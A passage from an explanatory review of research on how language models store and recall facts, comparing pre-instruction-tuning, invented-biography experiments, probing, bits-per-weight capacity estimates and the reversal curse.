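The 7B model's scores of 30.3% with the standard recipe and 48.1% with pre-instruction-tuning come from two different models, so the higher score is not a better measurement of what the first model knew. Rewording the questions for BERT left its weights unchanged, whereas pre-instruction-tuning changes the weights before the model trains on the test articles. The same article about *Barbie* then produces different updates to the weights.

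*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, describes pre-instruction-tuning similarly. It says that reordering training changes when a model consolidates different kinds of knowledge, and that later updates start from weights already partly suited to the new task.

The perplexities that Zhang and colleagues reported give some direct evidence that storage changes. The perplexity of the test biographies was 7.28 after five passes of ordinary continued pre-training, but 2.08 after pre-instruction-tuning with only three passes through those biographies. The second model had memorised much more of the text, so s had risen. Part of the difference may come from style, because the second model had also been trained on 1,136 similar biographies, and Wikipedia biographies tend to open in the same way.

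In the original experiment, ordinary training had already brought perplexity to 1, which left little room for the model to memorise more, so the improvement must come from something other than extra memorisation. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the model storing the facts in a form that suits questions. The early practice might also make the model better at recalling facts however it stores them, and the test scores can't separate these two effects.

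A direct test would take the model that had only gone through continued pre-training, keep its weights fixed, and look for the missing answers in other ways, such as rewording each question many times or examining the model's internal activity. If researchers recovered close to 48% of the answers and could rule out lucky guesses, then the facts were already in a usable form and the ordinary test had missed them. If they recovered only about 30%, pre-instruction-tuning must have added something. Jiang and colleagues tried only one method on an already trained model, instruction-tuning after training on the documents, and it recovered few additional answers.

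### Which of the four factors did the experiments vary?

Jiang and colleagues started every run from Llama-2's pretrained weights, so they didn't test the effect of random initialisation directly. Instead, they compared their results with those of Zhu and Li, who found that instruction-tuning after the documents didn't help a network that had started from random weights. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that general pre-training had given Llama-2 a head start. This is plausible, and a pretrained Llama-2 7B did reach 89.6% on invented biographies in a later experiment by Zhu and colleagues. But the studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Zhu and Li also used different models and different texts.

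The evidence on size is better but still mixed. After the standard recipe, 70B scored 16 points higher than 7B. Part of that lead existed before training, but training also improved 70B more, by 29.2 points compared with 20.8 for 7B. 70B made five passes and 7B made ten. More passes helped 7B, so the comparison may understate the advantage of size. However, both models are at least as large as the largest ones in the earlier studies, so the experiment doesn't show how a model as small as BART would have done with the same articles and amount of training.

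Exhaustive training has the strongest support of the four. The researchers varied the amount of training while keeping the model and the articles the same, and the score rose as perplexity fell. But the curves come from one model and one set of articles, and Mousavi and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the same holds for others.

Instruction-tuning added 2.7 points for 7B, which is about 34 questions, and 4.7 points for 70B. These gains are harder to interpret because the "untuned" models had some tuning too. After several passes through raw articles, the models no longer kept to the question-and-answer format, so the researchers included 64 question-answer pairs in continued pre-training. A model without this practice would presumably have scored lower than 27.6%. The 2.7 points therefore measure the difference between practicing on 64 questions and on about 8,500, and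 the effect of having any practice at all could be larger.

The standard recipe changed the number of questions and also added the 1,720 training articles. Two further runs with 7B show why this second change matters.

| Training of Llama-2 7B | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Test articles, with 64 question-answer pairs | 27.6% |
| Test articles, then questions about the training films | 27.1% |
| Training articles, then test articles | 26.9% |
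| All articles, then questions about the training films | 30.3% |

Neither the tuning questions nor the extra articles raised the score on their own. It rose only when the model had trained on the articles that the questions were about. This may be because questions about unseen articles mostly give the model practice in guessing rather than in recalling what it has stored. If instruction-tuning simply brought out whatever a model had stored, the questions alone should have raised the score somewhat.

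When the tuning questions and their articles were about subjects other than films, the 7B model scored 23.6% on the film questions after the standard recipe, four points lower than in the run with only 64 question-answer pairs. The 70B model scored 42.8%, about one point higher than in its 64-pair run. Most of the gain from instruction-tuning in the main experiment therefore depended on tuning material that closely resembled the test.

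## Does starting from random weights explain the failures?

Jiang and colleagues didn't test random initialisation, and their objection to it concerns only the study they cite as Zhu and Li. That study, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), trained networks from scratch until they could recite the biographies of 100,000 invented people. The networks then failed most of the questions about those people. They did worse than Llama-2, and the experiment was much more tightly controlled.

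### A hundred thousand invented people

A model trained on web text may be able to answer a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace because it learned the fact from a biography, or because its training text included the same question and its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people to rule out the second possibility.

Each person had a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The employer determined the work city. A program picked the other five attributes independently and at random, choosing among 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers.

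Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute, always in the same order. The program chose the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger's biography, for example, starts with her birth date, then mentions Princeton, MIT and her major in Communications, and ends with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Only the first sentence uses her name, and the others call her "she".

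The experiment had three steps:

1. A network with random weights trains on the biographies of all 100,000 people.
2. It trains on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. It answers the same six questions about the other 50,000.

As in the *Oppenheimer* example, the practice questions contain no facts about the people in the test, so every right answer, apart from lucky guesses, must come from the biographies.

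The network memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding text. When all its weights could change in step 2, it also learned nearly all the answers for the first 50,000 people. But for the other 50,000, it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly, even with the better of two fine-tuning settings. In the formula score = s × r, s was close to 1 and r was about a tenth.

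Even the 9.7% average overstates how well the network recalled facts. It got 33% of the birth dates right, and the birth date always came directly after the name. The other five attributes must then have averaged about 5%, and for one of them, the city of work, always answering "New York" would score 13.7%. Recall was close to zero for facts further from the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried many ways to fix the failure. Their main network had 124 million weights and was trained on each biography 540 times. A network with 682 million weights, or about 6,800 for each person, did no better after 1,350 passes. They also varied the learning rate and other fine-tuning settings, and tried LoRA as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so it should have helped a lot if fine-tuning had been erasing the biographies, but accuracy rose only slightly. More natural biographies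 written by a Llama model led to the same failure. A follow-up with a billion-weight network and up to 20 million people gave similar results.

Too little training and a lack of instruction-tuning therefore can't explain this result. Size is also an unlikely explanation, because although these networks were much smaller than Llama-2, they had ample room for the few facts they had to store. The remaining objections are that the networks started from random weights and weren't trained on any general text before the biographies.

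### Good results from the same random start

Random weights can't be the whole explanation either, because Allen-Zhu and Li got high scores from the same starting point by changing only the training text. They trained the first five networks in the table on biographies and then on questions about half the people, but trained the last one on both together from the beginning.

| Training text | Questions right |
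|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, shuffled sentences | 4.4% |
| Five rewordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| One set of sentences per person, shuffled five ways | 70% |
| Five rewordings per person, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, fixed order, mixed with the questions | 86.6% |

The networks trained first on biographies all took the same number of training steps. With five versions of each person's biography, each version appeared about a fifth as often, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training.

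The 86.6% is the more surprising figure, because the biographies were the same ones that had produced 9.7%. During mixed training, the network first learned the answers about the people whose questions it saw, then those people's biographies. It started to answer questions about everyone else only later. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test by practising on past papers. Questions also made up 80% of the training tokens, whereas only 2% of the training text of the first Llama model came from Stack Exchange, a collection of question-and-answer websites.

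Training on text about other people can also help. Allen-Zhu and Li added five reworded and shuffled biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, then fine-tuned the network on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With biographies written by Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

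This supports Jiang and colleagues' idea of a head start. The web describes many real people repeatedly in different words, so a model trained on web text may have had much the same practice as the network trained on text about celebrities.

But general text was not enough. Another run replaced the celebrities' biographies with 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia and books, which made up half of the training sentences. The network's English improved, but it still struggled with questions about the remaining biographies. This is the study's most direct evidence on general text, but the network had about 300 million weights and read the general text alongside the biographies rather than beforehand. Llama-2 had read far more text, and Jiang and colleagues believe that this included questions with answers. The celebrities also helped less when their biographies had a different format from everyone else's,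 so the practice may need to closely resemble the later task.

### Where a fact is stored

Allen-Zhu and Li used position probing to find out why the order of sentences mattered so much. At each token in a text, a network computes a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest network here, and uses the list to predict the next token. Position probing tests which facts can be recovered from these numbers at different points in a biography.

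The researchers froze a trained network, gave it a biography and recorded the numbers at six points, each just before an attribute. For each point, they trained linear classifiers, simple programs that can only add up the numbers with different weights, to predict the attributes that hadn't appeared yet. They also allowed a small adjustment to the way the network takes in tokens. They trained the classifiers on half of the people and tested them on the rest.

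The results for the employer are typical. In the network trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the classifier's accuracy was about 2% until the token just before the employer's name, close to the 1.5% achievable by guessing. At that token it jumped to 99.5%. In the network trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100% for all six attributes when only the person's name had appeared.

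The first network had apparently learned to predict the employer from everything before it, for example that someone born on this date in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT works at Meta. This works well for predicting the next token, because with 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, those two attributes single out almost everyone. But a question about Anya's employer includes only her name, and during training the network could predict the job without connecting it directly to the name. Shuffling the sentences makes the other attributes unreliable cues, because a different one may come first each time, so the network learns to rely on the name, which always comes first. This also explains why the birth date was the easiest attribute in the fixed-order biographies, since only the name came before it.

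In a second kind of probe, the network's input was only a person's name. The better a classifier could predict the person's attributes from the network's activations, the more questions the network answered correctly after fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that fine-tuning works only if the network has already linked the facts to the name.

A model may also recall facts in ways that are not tied to the name. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* transplanted selected weights from a fine-tuned model into the original one and found two routes to a newly learned fact. The model could add the information while processing the name, or retrieve it at the last token before the answer. One route was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed both.

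Models with general pre-training show a similar link between probing and later use. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied eleven such models with 2 to 27 billion weights. For 70 relations, such as which continent a place is in, they measured how well a linear classifier could read the answer from a model's internal numbers at the subject's name. Then they gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe, and taught the model the labels for some of the places. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

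Within each model, the classifier's accuracy on a relation correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the model's success on the places left out. The model's ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These correlations are across relations, and learning a new label is a different task from answering a question. Still, the results show that pretrained models can also state facts that they can't easily use in other ways.

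### Llama-2 on the invented biographies

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on biographies from the same project, which looks like the test that could settle the matter.

| Llama-2 7B on questions about the invented people | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Before training, closed-book | 2.9% |
| After continued pre-training on the biographies | 29.6% |
| After pre-instruction-tuning, then the biographies | 58.1% |
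| Before training, open-book | 95.2% |

For this experiment, the pre-instruction-tuning used Wikipedia articles and questions on subjects other than films. It contained nothing about the invented people.

The 2.9% score is almost certainly from guessing. If the questions covered the six attributes equally, a program that always gave the most common answer for each attribute would score about 2.7%, almost all of it from answering "New York" for the city of work. Continued pre-training closed 29% of the gap to the open-book score, the same share as on the film articles, and pre-instruction-tuning closed 60%.

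Comparing 29.6% with 9.7% doesn't show that general pre-training tripled the model's recall, because Jiang and colleagues don't state which version of the biographies they used. Their name for the dataset, "bioS", covers 16 versions, from one fixed-order biography per person to five reworded and shuffled ones. Networks trained from scratch scored anywhere from 4.4% to 96.6% depending on the version. Llama-2 did three times as well as such a network if it read the fixed-order biographies, but less than a third as well if it read the five shuffled rewordings.

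Jiang and colleagues also don't say how many people they included, and a thousand biographies are easier to memorise than a hundred thousand. The 9.7% came from a network that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies and then on questions about half of the 100,000 people. Neither of the procedures Jiang and colleagues used to train Llama-2 had that second stage. Its absence probably lowered Llama-2's score, while a smaller set of people would have raised it.

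Llama-2 7B reached 89.6% in the later experiment by Zhu and colleagues. This result shows how much the score can depend on the text and the training method, even with the same starting weights.

### "Different" or "confirms"?

The two teams disagree about how their results relate. Jiang and colleagues say their finding differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's, because instruction-tuning after training on the documents helped Llama-2 but not the earlier, randomly initialised network. In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Allen-Zhu and Li write that Jiang and colleagues' work "confirms" that Allen-Zhu and Li's results also hold for a pretrained Llama model.

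Jiang and colleagues base their reading on the film articles, where instruction-tuning added a few points for both sizes of Llama-2. Allen-Zhu and Li's footnote doesn't say which of their results it means. Their conclusion, however, cites the same work when it recommends putting questions into training earlier, and on that point the two studies do agree:

| | Random start, one fixed-order biography per person | Llama-2 7B, film articles |
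|---|---|---|
| Documents, then questions | 9.7% | 30.3% |
| Documents and questions mixed | 86.6% | 39.4% |

Mixing was better in both cases, by 77 points for the network that started from random weights and by 9 points for Llama-2. So Allen-Zhu and Li are right that a model with general pre-training can store documents, go through the standard recipe and still miss most of the questions. But "confirms" is too strong for their most striking result, because Llama-2's recall was well above zero.

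Jiang and colleagues are right that Llama-2 did better with the standard recipe, but they attribute the difference to the wrong stage of training. Llama-2 already scored 27.6% before the full instruction-tuning, which added less than 3 points. A network trained only on biographies has never seen a question, so we would not expect it to answer one before fine-tuning. If general pre-training helped Llama-2, it mainly improved what the model could do before instruction-tuning, and had less effect on what the tuning added. The film articles and the biographies are also very different texts, so the starting weights may not explain all of the difference.

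Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They repeated the biography experiment with three models that already had general pre-training (Llama-3.2, Pythia and Qwen-3, each with roughly 3 to 4 billion weights). The models trained on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them, either one after the other or mixed together. With both methods, the models memorized the biographies and learned to answer the practice questions. But on questions about the other 5,000 people, models given mixed training scored more than 38 points higher.

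The researchers then estimated how much of what a model had stored was lost at the moment of recall. They trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the model's internal numbers after a question, and applied the same classifier to the numbers after the matching part of the biography. Their measure is

failure ratio = (accuracy from biography − accuracy from question) / accuracy from biography

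This ratio equals 1 − r if we take the accuracy from the biography as s and the accuracy from the question as the score. For Llama-3.2, the ratio was high after training in sequence and low after mixed training. The models trained in sequence also relied on all the preceding text of a biography to produce a fact, while those given mixed training relied on the person's name and the words for the attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same dependence on earlier text in networks that started from random weights.

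So models can fail without a random start, and the high scores from scratch show that they can also succeed with one. A random start may still make the failure worse. The gap of 38 points is about half the original 77, but Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues also used a tenth as many people and much larger models. None of these experiments changed only the starting weights.

### What general pre-training could supply

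If general pre-training does help, it must leave something in the weights that makes later facts easier to use. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) propose what that might be in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, on sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then predict that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, although this wasn't in any training sentence. To do so, it had to retrieve the new fact and combine it with something it had already learned.

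Feng and colleagues call the components that do this work extractive structures and divide them into three groups. Some store the new fact, others use the prompt to look it up, and the rest turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, but only the changes in the storing components matter for the new fact, so the components that look it up and process it must already exist before fine-tuning.

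Where the model stores the fact also matters. OLMo processes text through 32 layers in sequence. When the researchers froze the first 24 layers during fine-tuning, the model still learned perfectly where each person lived but became much worse at predicting the language. Freezing the last 8 layers instead did almost no harm. The pattern reversed for another kind of inference, which needed the new fact at the second step instead of the first. A model can therefore recall a fact perfectly but be unable to use it to answer a particular question because of where the fact is stored.

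Feng and colleagues suggest that extractive structures form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. It can then predict the text either by memorising the consequence or by learning to derive it from the stored fact. Such consequences would appear all the time in web text, where a page about someone's move to Tokyo may come before a page about their Japanese lessons.

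To test the idea, they made up a rule that OLMo couldn't have learned before. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained the model on "dax" facts and their "wug" consequences in different orders, then on new "dax" facts about people who hadn't appeared in the earlier training. The model applied the rule to the new people much better if the earlier facts had come before their consequences, or had been mixed with them, than if the consequences had come first. It had learned all of the training sentences in every order. The paper reports the same effect in similar models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

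They also managed to move the skill from one copy of the model to another. They took the change in weights from the second half of training, when a model that knew the facts was learning the consequences, and added it to a copy that had learned different facts:

new weights = weights after the different facts + (weights after facts and consequences − weights after facts only)

The score was the average rank of the right answer among the options, where 0 is best. For consequences of the different facts, it improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the transplanted change came from a model that had learned the consequences without the facts, the score was still 8.38. The transplant must have carried something like a general method for getting from a fact to its consequence, along with some memorised answers.

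This is good evidence that training can build reusable machinery for recall, which a network with random weights would lack. But it doesn't by itself explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's network failed. That network also learned facts first and was then trained on questions about half of them, which should have let it build this machinery. The probing results suggest that it failed because it had stored the employer under a combination of earlier attributes, leaving no direct link from the name for any new machinery to use.

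A mathematical analysis suggests that random starting weights do not explain the failures. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) studied a much simplified version of the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. Their network starts from random weights and trains on sentences that link a subject to an answer through a phrase such as "was born in" or "hails from". It then trains on questions about some of the subjects. They proved that it can learn to answer questions about the others.

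The condition is that the questions cover enough of the phrases. In the first stage, the network stores each fact under the phrases in which it appeared. In the second, it has to connect the question format to those phrases. It doesn't need to see every fact again, because one fact stored under "hails from" helps to unlock others stored in the same way. If there are R possible phrases, each fact appears with K of them, and fine-tuning uses n facts, then with enough fine-tuning facts

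error rate ≤ R · exp(−nK² / 2R²)

With 50 phrases and 2,000 fine-tuning facts, the limit is about 0.2% at five phrases per fact. At one phrase per fact, the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Xu and Chen also proved that if nK is too small compared with R, the model can fail to retrieve a substantial share of the facts it has stored.

A GPT-2 network trained from scratch on facts about films and their directors showed the predicted trends. It correctly answered more questions about films left out of fine-tuning when each fact had appeared in more phrasings and when fine-tuning included more questions. Only the choice of fine-tuning facts was tested with the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B. That model answered 26.4% of questions correctly after fine-tuning on the capitals of well-known places, and 20.9% after fine-tuning on the capitals of obscure ones.

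The formula fits the benefit of rewording but not the failure on fixed-order biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 templates per attribute and questions about 50,000 people. For those numbers, the formula gives an error rate below about 0.2% even with one wording per fact, but the real network got about 90% of the answers wrong. Part of the mismatch may come from the theorem's other assumptions, which include an extremely wide network. But the simplified sentences also contain only one fact each, and the simplified network ignores word order, so it can't make the mistake found by probing, where the real network learned Anya's employer from her birthday and university instead of her name.

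## Do larger models store more, or only recall more?

On the invented biographies, a network with 682 million weights failed as badly as one with 124 million, but on the film articles, Llama-2 70B scored 16 points higher than Llama-2 7B. A larger model might do better because it has room for more facts, which raises s in the formula score = s × r, or because it recalls more of what it has stored, which raises r. Knowing how much a network can hold helps separate these two explanations.

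### Counting facts in bits

In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured storage in bits. Picking out one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and a network that knows nothing about Anya Briar Forger lacks all of them. If training brings the probability of MIT up to one half, 1 bit of surprisal remains, so the network has stored 7.2 bits. The researchers counted only the tokens that carry facts and ignored the wording around them. For each person,

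bits stored = (log₂ N₀ − surprisal of the name) + (log₂ S₀ − surprisal of the attributes)

N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. Adding this up over all the people and dividing by the number of weights gives the network's capacity ratio.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
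| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Major | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |
| All attributes (before rounding) | | 47.6 |

A perfect network would have no surprisal left on the attributes, but it would still have some on the names because it can't know which of the 100,000 people the next biography will describe. Learning which names exist adds log₂(160,000,000 / 100,000), or 10.6 bits per person. With the attributes, the total is about 58 bits per person, or 5.8 million bits for all 100,000.

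Allen-Zhu and Li then trained GPT-2-type networks with 1 million to 500 million weights on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, nearly always in a new wording, the best networks stored at least 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. Networks learned almost all the facts when storing them required no more than 1.8 bits per weight. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the most any network stored was about 1 bit per weight.

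Lack of room cannot explain the failure on the biographies. At 2 bits per weight, the 682-million-weight network that failed could have held almost 1.4 billion bits, more than 200 times what the facts required. The smaller network had room to spare even at 1 bit per weight. Both also had to memorise which of about 50 templates each sentence used, but that adds only 34 bits a person. The larger network wasn't short of exposures either, since it had gone through every biography 1,350 times.

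The same arithmetic applies roughly to BART, which could recite almost none of the 20,000 SQuAD passages after training on them. It had about 20,000 weights for each passage. A 200-token passage would need 2,000 bits even at 10 bits per token, so BART should have had enough room at 1 bit per weight, unless its earlier training had already filled most of it. It more likely failed because it saw each passage too few times during training.

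The capacity ratio is calculated from surprisals on biographical text, so it doesn't depend on whether a network can answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the measurement with a single unchanging biography per person and found a peak of about 2 bits per weight, only slightly lower than before. Yet a network trained on this kind of text and then fine-tuned answered 4.4% of the questions. Two networks can therefore store about the same number of bits but differ almost completely in what they can be brought to say.

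By the 2-bit rule, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. Real training text is much less favourable to storing facts. When they added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 if the facts were seen 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they were seen 1,000 times. A model trained on the web may therefore hold far fewer rare facts than its size would allow.

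### Memorising random strings

A later estimate of capacity is almost twice as high. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, put it at about 3.6 bits per weight for models of the GPT type. They trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million weights on strings of 64 tokens, each token picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. A random token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704. They counted a string as memorised to the extent that the trained network could compress it:

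bits memorised = 704 − surprisal of the string under the trained network

When the dataset had few strings, the networks memorised all of them. As it grew, the total amount they memorised levelled off. At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with a million weights stores the equivalent of about 5,100 strings, even if it is trained on more.

Random strings have no patterns to learn, so every bit the network saves must come from memory. With the biographies, the network also has to use some of its weights to learn English sentences, which Allen-Zhu and Li don't count. This probably explains some of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, though the two teams also trained their networks differently. Both estimates are lower bounds in one respect, because gradient-based training may not find the most compact way to store information.

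How much a model can store depends much more on the number of weights than on their precision. Rounding trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely changed Allen-Zhu and Li's result, and training with 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised Morris and colleagues' average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

For real text, Morris and colleagues split what a model can predict into two parts. They count as generalisation whatever a reference model, trained on a much larger collection that includes the same passages, can also predict, and they call the remainder unintended memorisation. BERT's guess that a composer called Francesco Bartolomeo Conti came from an Italian city would mostly count as generalisation. In their experiments, models trained on a large enough dataset completed passages from it hardly more often than passages they had never seen, so completing a text correctly does not prove that a model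 memorised it.

### Asking models to write down everything they know

Capacity in these experiments grows in proportion to the number of weights, but measured knowledge in real models grows more slowly. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three sizes of Llama-3.1 write out their knowledge of deep learning, machine-learning systems and probabilistic methods. A program split each subject into five subfields and each of those into five more, then kept prompting for statements until few new ones appeared. Other models removed duplicates and statements with no real content. The researchers pooled the remaining statements and calculated each model's share of the pool, which they called recall.

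| Llama-3.1 | Share of the pooled statements | Share of a model's statements that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 27.3% | 81.2% |
| 70B | 36.9% | 89.0% |
| 405B | 39.0% | 87.7% |

The largest model has about 50 times as many weights as the smallest but produced only 1.4 times as many valid statements. Most of the increase came between the 8B and 70B models, and on deep learning the 70B model produced slightly more valid statements than the 405B model.

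These shares are a poor guide to what each model has stored. The 8B model's share is 27.3%, but it may also have stored some of the other 72.7%. The shares add up to 103.2%, and would add up to exactly 100% if every statement came from only one model, so at most about 3% of the pool can have come from more than one. A 405B model is unlikely to be ignorant of nearly everything that an 8B model wrote about deep learning. More likely, each model wrote down a different sample of what it knew, or the software failed to recognise the same fact in different words.

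The prompting method affected the number of statements much more than model size did. With the 405B model, the branching method yielded about 20 times as many statements as simply asking for more. It also used many more prompts, but the weights were the same, so stopping after the simple requests would have missed most of what the model could say. Yang and colleagues' "knowledge scaling law" is safest to read as a finding about how much models produce under one procedure, which leaves open whether small models store less knowledge or only state less of what they store.

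### Why small models lose rare material

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a reason to expect that larger models do store more. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. In one task, 100 arbitrary tokens have a hidden order, and each example gives two of the tokens and a label for how they compare. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in each batch of training text to one in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they could also compare pairs that weren't in the training data.

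The explanation starts from a simplified mathematical model in which a network has room for N features, and training keeps the N most useful ones:

usefulness of a feature = how often its task appears × how much the feature reduces the loss on that task

If one task makes up 0.25% of the training data and another makes up 10%, a feature for the rarer task must reduce that task's loss 40 times as much to be equally useful. A small network therefore fills up with features for common tasks. It could learn the rare task if trained on that task alone, but it doesn't learn it from a mixture, even with unlimited data.

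Huang and colleagues observed this in the simplified setting by withholding the rare task for a while and then presenting many examples at once. Small networks learned something from each burst, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next one. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak, and what the networks learned about the rare task accumulated. The OLMo models behaved similarly. In the 1B model, updates from ordinary text barely moved the weights along the direction needed to learn the invented task, while in the 20M model they often conflicted with it.

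Unlike these tasks, most of the facts in this debate don't follow rules. Nobody can work out Jennifer Lame's films from other editors' films, for example. But when a fact appears only once in many thousands of batches, the model also has to retain it until it appears again, so the same mechanism probably applies. Allen-Zhu and Li's result with junk text also suggests this. Huang and colleagues didn't test models with more than 4 billion weights or unusually long training, and they present their account as one of several complementary explanations of why size helps.

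Competition of this kind matters mainly in pre-training. When Llama-2 was trained on 256 film articles ten times in a row, there was little other text in between to overwrite what it had learned from them.

### Knowledge that smaller models leave unused

Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure storage and use separately. They first identified which of the 34,000 LAMA facts a model could complete, then built a second task from only those facts. Given a question such as where Barack Obama graduated from, the model had to pick "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" over wrong or irrelevant sentences, such as one that names Stanford. They fine-tuned the model on 60% of those facts and tested it on the other 40%.

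A model that could use everything it knew should have scored close to 100%, but none did. Among models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, the larger ones knew more of the original facts, but the gap between what they knew and what they could use remained. Kazemnejad and colleagues probably overstate how much knowledge was unusable, because their test required the model to rank the right sentence above more than 300 others, and some of the facts it "knew" may have been lucky completions. Their result is still an early sign that storing more facts doesn't automatically make a model better at using them.

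The results differ for more recent models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) compared the option a model chose with the option that a linear classifier could read from the model's internal numbers just before it answered. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a collection about common misconceptions.

| Model | Model's own answers | Classifier | Gap |
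|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5% | 78.7% | 22.2 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.6% | 85.8% | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.5% | 89.1% | 9.6 points |

From 4B to 32B, the models' own answers improved by 23 points, but the classifier's score improved by only about 10. If the classifier's score measures what a model has stored, a little less than half of the models' improvement came from storing more, and the rest came from making better use of what they had stored.

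There are two reasons to be cautious about that split. The researchers trained the classifier on other TruthfulQA questions with the right answers marked, so it may have learned what a true answer to a trick question tends to look like. The small Qwen3 models may also have learned partly by imitating larger ones (distillation), which could give them more stored knowledge than their size suggests. Park and colleagues raise this possibility, but note that models trained without distillation also have large gaps, such as 19.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

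They also tried to close the gap by adjusting a model's internal numbers as it answered, so that its choice followed the classifier. This raised Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7% to 73.5% and Qwen3-32B from 79.5% to 84.0%. On questions without answer options, the same method raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

On ordinary knowledge questions, the classifier did little better than the models themselves. It beat both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.2 points on science and engineering exam questions, and by about 3 points on humanities questions. TruthfulQA is unusual because its wrong options are things people often say, which may draw a model away from an answer it has available. The evidence that larger models access their knowledge better is therefore strong for questions with a tempting wrong answer, but much weaker for plain facts.

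### Facts that work in only one direction

In a failure called the reversal curse, a model trained on a sentence such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" may be able to say who Daphne Barrington is but fail to name the film's director. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, each in 30 wordings that kept the name and the description in the same order.

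| Order in training | GPT-3 175B, question in the same order | GPT-3 175B, question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, also scored close to zero on the reversed questions. Berglund and colleagues then compared the probability of the correct name with the probability of a random name from the dataset, and found no detectable difference at any model size. So the models weren't just ranking the correct name slightly below a wrong one. Adding examples of other facts in both orders didn't help, and neither did enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents. The models could easily reverse a statement if it was in the prompt.

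The team also asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. Berglund and colleagues add that training may have led GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same imbalance.

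Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in Part 3.2 of their series, where they controlled all of the training text. Their networks could not name the person born on a given date in a given city, even after training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person with the full name at the start of every sentence. They still scored near zero when given every attribute and asked only for the first name. Mixing questions into training didn't help, and neither did using models 5.5 times larger, trained on 50 times as many people. The networks succeeded only when some attributes came before the name in the training text.

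The weights still contained the information. A program could ask the network for the date of birth of each of the 100,000 names and pick out the match. But the network had no direct path from the date to the name, and adding weights didn't create one.

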